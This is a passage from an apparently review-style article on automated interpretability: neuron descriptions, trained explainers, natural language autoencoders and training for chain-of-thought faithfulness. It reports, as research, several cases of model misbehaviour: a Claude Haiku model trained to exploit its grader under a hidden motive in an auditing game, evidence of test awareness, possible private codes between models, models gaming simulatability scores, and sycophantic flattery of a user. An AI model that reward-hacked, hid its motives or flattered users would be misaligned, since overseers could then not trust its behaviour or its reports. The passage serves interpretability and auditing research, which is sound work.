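| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both automated methods beat random grouping, and the agent again had no consistent advantage. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores also agreed better with the published ones, but in the Pythia circuit score and agreement were almost unrelated.

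The swap test scores only the groups, not their descriptions, so an agent could group the right heads together and explain them falsely without losing points. The descriptions still need a separate test of what each one predicts.

### Cammarata's case for legible neurons

Agents can run far more experiments than people can, and some researchers think this has changed the prospects for explaining individual neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued in October 2026 that most neurons in modern language models have one understandable function. Cammarata started OpenAI's 2023 project on explaining neurons and now works at Goodfire, an AI startup.

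Cammarata argues in the essay that neurons come to respond to unrelated things mostly by growing from a single starting point, and rejects the usual explanation that networks run out of neurons and pack several concepts into each. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cats and cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), citing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that both have in common.

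The essay's main figures come from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the audits count each direction as a separate "pole". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. OpenAI's project had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure.

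These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the audit includes. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the 90 per cent as a rough guide.

The idea of growth also makes it easy to explain mistakes afterwards, because almost any two topics have some connection. Once someone knows that a neuron fires on both "iy" and "do it yourself", the link is obvious, but few people would have predicted it from "iy" alone. To test the idea properly, an agent would have to predict a neuron's further uses before looking for them.

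Early critics focused on the lack of firm evidence. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work.

Goodfire published more evidence in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in three ways:

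- A judge model used a description to tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts, with 95 per cent accuracy.
- The researchers removed a neuron's activations and replaced them with activations simulated from its description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that it was possible to repair.
- A model used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

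The replacement test is the most convincing because it checks whether a description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. The 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence because random texts are rarely near misses. If the neuron is seldom active, a description can also reach that accuracy with low precision. The specially written texts show that a description identifies something the neuron responds to, but not that it covers everything the neuron responds to.

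Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations at each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. This supports their decision to focus on strong activations.

However, that result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models. Goodfire's model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its neurons for each token, and it kept about 7.8 per cent of the neurons in its chosen experts. To stay within the same rise in error, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9 per cent of its neurons and the largest 21.5 per cent. The share falls as models grow, but the number kept per token rises about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest. Even if every neuron had a clear description, someone explaining a single answer from a large model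 would have a great many descriptions to read.

Independent work partly supports Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention "John". The 1 per cent figure does not rule out neurons that add one concept in some texts and a different one in others.

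A further objection is that a description that agents wrote and tested on ordinary text could be accurate there but fail in unfamiliar situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) starts from the premise that interpretability research set out to explain, and if possible anticipate, unexpected behaviour in such situations. Checking for this failure would require inputs from outside the agents' text collection.

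## Training models to give explanations that predict

Researchers can use a predictor's score to train an explainer, as well as to choose the best of several explanations. The trained explainer writes high-scoring explanations on its first attempt, which saves a great deal of money. But training weakens the score as evidence, because the explainer learns to do whatever raises the score, whether or not it makes the explanation truer.

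Testing on new inputs reveals when an explanation scored well by luck, but finding a flaw in the test itself requires a different kind of test. If the test contains no inputs that expose narrow explanations, an explainer trained on it may learn to write such explanations, and they will score just as well on new inputs chosen the same way.

### Learning from the best of many descriptions

At the research lab Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B at a cost of about 4.6 cents each. They trained their explainers in five steps:

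1. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 descriptions of each of 2,000 neurons, working from varying samples of the texts that activated the neuron most.
2. A predictor simulated the neuron's activations on held-out texts from each description. The score was the correlation with the real activations.
3. The researchers trained GPT-4o mini to produce the highest-scoring description for each neuron.
4. The trained explainer wrote 25 descriptions of every neuron in the model, and the best one went into a public database.
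5. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the database entries for 8,000 neurons. This small explainer scored higher than the trained GPT-4o mini.

Writing many candidate explanations helps because their quality varies widely. For one neuron, the description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

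The descriptions in the database scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. Some of that lead may come from how the test was done. The predictor was another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers had trained on GPT-4o mini's descriptions but not on the human writers'. Each database entry was also the best of 25 attempts. The texts used for scoring were the 20 that activated the neuron most plus five random ones, so descriptions rarely lost points for being too broad.

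### Rewarding explanations that activate the feature

*SAEExplainer* takes its reward from the subject model instead of a predictor. The researchers give the explainer no example texts. They add the feature's direction to the explainer's activations at a placeholder in the prompt, and the explainer describes that direction in words.

The explainer first learns to imitate explanations from Neuronpedia. It then writes several explanations for each new feature, and another model writes texts to fit each one. The score of an explanation e is the highest activation that any of its texts T(e) produces:

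s(e) = max a(t), for t in T(e).

The researchers pair the highest-scoring explanation with one that sounds plausible but scores clearly lower. Training the explainer on these pairs makes the better explanation more probable relative to the worse one. They then repeat the process with the improved explainer. For one feature, the first version of the explainer produced "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from that explanation activated the feature. After two rounds of training, the explanation was about the building, commissioning and cancellation of Royal Navy ships, and every text written from it activated the feature.

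This reward counts only the best text, so an explanation can receive full marks even if most of its texts fail. Like other tests on generated texts, it also does not penalise explanations for being too narrow. For example, another trained explanation describes film titles containing the word "Hates". Sample titles such as "She Hates Paris" activated the feature strongly, but the reward did not depend on whether "hates" also activates it in an ordinary sentence.

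The paper compares the trained explainer with four others, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two layers of each of three models. One test measured how reliably texts written from an explanation activated the feature, which is close to what the reward measures. The trained explainer beat the best competitor on this test by an average of 5.6 points. It also led by an average of 3.9 points on the output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, in which a model matches a description to the effects of strengthening the feature. The lead on the output test is better evidence that the explanations improved, because training never rewarded performance on that test. In one of the six layers, though, the trained explainer did slightly worse on the output test than its best competitor.

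SAEExplainer has so far worked only when the explainer has the same architecture as the subject model. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) removes this restriction with an adapter that translates another model's feature directions.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Instead of one unit, the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the whole list of numbers that a layer produces at a token. An explainer turns this activation, h, into a few short paragraphs. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only the text and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ. Both models start as copies of the subject model, and the researchers train them together to minimise

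‖h − ĥ‖².

The researchers train the reconstructor with ordinary regression and the explainer with reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely. They report the share of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation.

This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to a person. In some early runs, the explainer produced garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers now start by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalise the explainer for moving too far from the style of those summaries. Training on the summaries alone brings the variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6–0.8. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, other researchers reached 0.7 on a Qwen model with a fifth of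 the usual number of training documents.

An explainer and reconstructor trained together could develop a private code. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their paragraphs. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions also became more informative. On five tests where the researchers knew something the activation should contain, scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

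The autoencoders did better in an auditing game, in which auditors looked for the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained this model to exploit supposed flaws in the system grading its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors who could not see the training data identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an autoencoder, and in less than 3 per cent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned the model's odd habits but not the motive that linked them.

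### False claims in the descriptions

The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the subject model is reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such errors stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

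This can happen because a false claim can still help the reconstructor. For example, it can produce roughly the right activation from a claim about an invented chronicle if the dynasty is right. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction most, followed by false claims related to the passage, then unrelated false claims. These differences were too noisy to show which individual claims were false. Broad themes were more often correct than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often correct than those that appeared once.

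Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the objective itself is the problem. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does. Similarly, a library shelf mark can lead to the right book without describing its contents.

The objection matters most for claims about what a model believes, because nobody can check these against the text. Anthropic reports that the descriptions indicated Claude knew it was being tested in 26 per cent of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The figure for test prompts fell or stayed level when researchers made them more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and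 real use, but they point out that the results would be the same if the model represented the prompts as artificial-looking rather than believing it was being tested.

Interventions test explanations more directly. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description of the model's activations to say that even numbers were penalised, reconstructed activations from the old and new descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the description must have captured something that affects the choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that it could have captured a representation of the instructions instead of a belief.

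*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested another common objection, that an explainer may only restate the text around the activation. It used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The explainers' descriptions contained the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions, so the explainers were not just copying, although some hints may have made the word easy to guess. To reduce false statements, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) adds preference training, in which the explainer learns from comparisons between better and worse descriptions.

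### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other answers

Training can also target the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that lets a predictor foresee the model's answer to an altered question. The method has five steps, and the last four repeat in every round of training:

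1. The researchers prepare pairs of questions. In the cue setting, the original question contains a remark such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the altered version omits it. In the general setting, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least".
2. The model reasons about both questions and answers them.
3. A predictor reads the original question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the altered question. If it is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
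4. If the predictor is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, with up to ten attempts to make the prediction succeed. In the cue setting, the rewritten reasoning states openly that the cue influenced the answer.
5. The researchers train the model to make faithful reasoning more likely and unfaithful reasoning less likely.

The last step minimises

L = −R log p(r⁺) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻)),

where p(r⁺) and p(r⁻) are the probabilities of the faithful and unfaithful reasoning together with their answers. The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the predictor, compared with seeing the answer alone.

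In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and gave no sign that her opinion had affected its answer. After training, it still agreed, but its reasoning showed that it was flattering her. The model first concluded that most people would disapprove, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

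For cues, Hase and Potts measure success by √(recall × specificity). Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the predictor correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of unaffected answers that it correctly identifies as unaffected. A model that always gave the cue as the reason for its answer would score zero. They report an overall gain of 35 points, and gains of 31 to 48 points on four individual datasets. The improvement carried over to cues and datasets that the model had not seen in training, so it had learned more than a few fixed phrases.

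With general questions, the predictor's accuracy rose by only 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning, since a predictor that saw only the original answer improved too. This is a risk whenever researchers train the subject model on its own simulatability, because the model can raise its score by changing its behaviour without changing its explanations.

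The method also largely failed on cues against an answer, such as a hidden comment marking an option as incorrect. Training on such cues raised Qwen3-235B's score from 53 to 57 per cent, while for cues in favour of an answer the score rose from 34 to 72 per cent. Hase and Potts suggest that language models may handle negation poorly. Training on cues also did not help with general questions, and training on general questions did not help with cues. The 35 points therefore measure success on one kind of influence, and the 2 points are a better guide to how much the training improves explanations in general.

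### Training on CHIVE's experiments

*Would this change your answer?* trained models on data from CHIVE's experiments on odd behaviour in real conversations. In the simpler of two tasks, the model saw its own conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and predicted whether the edit would change its behaviour. Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 of these yes-or-no questions and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The larger model had run its own investigations, so it could not have been learning from a stronger investigator.

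Both models improved on new conversations, including a set from a different source, an automated testing tool. On each set, their AUC was within 0.03 of that of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without special training. They also improved on planted cues, which the training data did not target. The table shows how often each model predicted that removing the cue would change its answer. The first figure is for cases where removing the cue did change the answer, and the second is for cases where it did not.

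| Subject model and cue | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hints | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hints | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the small model nearly always answered yes and the large one nearly always answered no, so their answers contained little information. Training helped both, but the large model still answered yes too rarely.

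The second task was to write a free-form explanation. This would be more useful in practice, because an explanation can point to a cause that nobody has thought of testing. After training, Qwen3.5-397B's explanations were right about whether the cue had affected its answer 68 per cent of the time, up from 59 per cent. Qwen3-8B did not improve. After training, its explanations cited the user's opinion as a cause in 84 per cent of cases where the opinion had affected the answer and in 82 per cent of cases where it had not. They sounded candid but gave readers almost no way to tell the two kinds of case apart.

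On new conversations, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. They confidently described specific edits and their effects, but were often wrong. Even a rough account of a long conversation may help a weak predictor. A strong predictor already does well from the transcript alone, so a false detail can reduce its accuracy more.

The training material may have encouraged this confidence. Each target was an investigator's report, with lines such as "I correctly identify the range about 97% of the time" when the parameters have neutral names. The investigator had measured that figure, but a model that learns to write such reports will produce similar figures for experiments that nobody has run. But a version trained on short paragraphs instead of full reports did no better or worse overall, so the format alone is unlikely to be the cause.

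Training a model to explain itself can also change the behaviour to be explained. The labels describe the original model, so they become less accurate as the model changes. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty that kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary responses almost unchanged. The model's predictions did not improve, so changes in its behaviour were probably not what limited its accuracy.

### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider can?

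A model might predict its own behaviour well because it has privileged access, meaning information about its internal state that an outside observer lacks. It might also have learned how it tends to behave, which another model could learn equally well from the same evidence. Studies disagree about which is the case, partly because they compare different things:

| Study | Comparison | Task | Advantage for the model itself |
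|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Its explanations against those of other models that gave the same answer | Altered records and dilemmas | 2 to 4 points |
| Li and colleagues | Its trained predictions against those of another trained model | Removing a planted hint | Yes |
| CHIVE | Its trained predictions against those of another model trained on the same data | Editing real conversations | None found |

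The advantage that Mayne and colleagues found doesn't require privileged access. Suppose a model gives too much weight to age when it predicts heart disease. It may well do the same when it explains the prediction, because the same bias affects both. An outside model that has never seen the first model's other predictions has no information about that bias.

Cross-training removes this difference by giving both models the same evidence. For CHIVE's test, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 examples of Qwen's behaviour, then trained fresh copies of both on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it.

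This conflicts with the 2026 study by Li, Guo and colleagues, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, which found an advantage with the same two models, so the choice of models can't account for the difference. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, since a 2024 study by Binder, Chua and colleagues found no advantage on planted hints with a different pair of models. They also suggest that a model must learn how the subject generally behaves before private information can help. A model could learn this quickly with a single planted hint, but with thousands of unrelated conversations, both models may still have been learning it when training ended.

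Repeating the cross-training test with increasing amounts of CHIVE data would help decide between these suggestions. If the second is right, the subject model should eventually predict its own behaviour more accurately than a separate model does. If it never does, researchers could train a separate model to make the predictions without losing accuracy, which would also leave the subject model unchanged.
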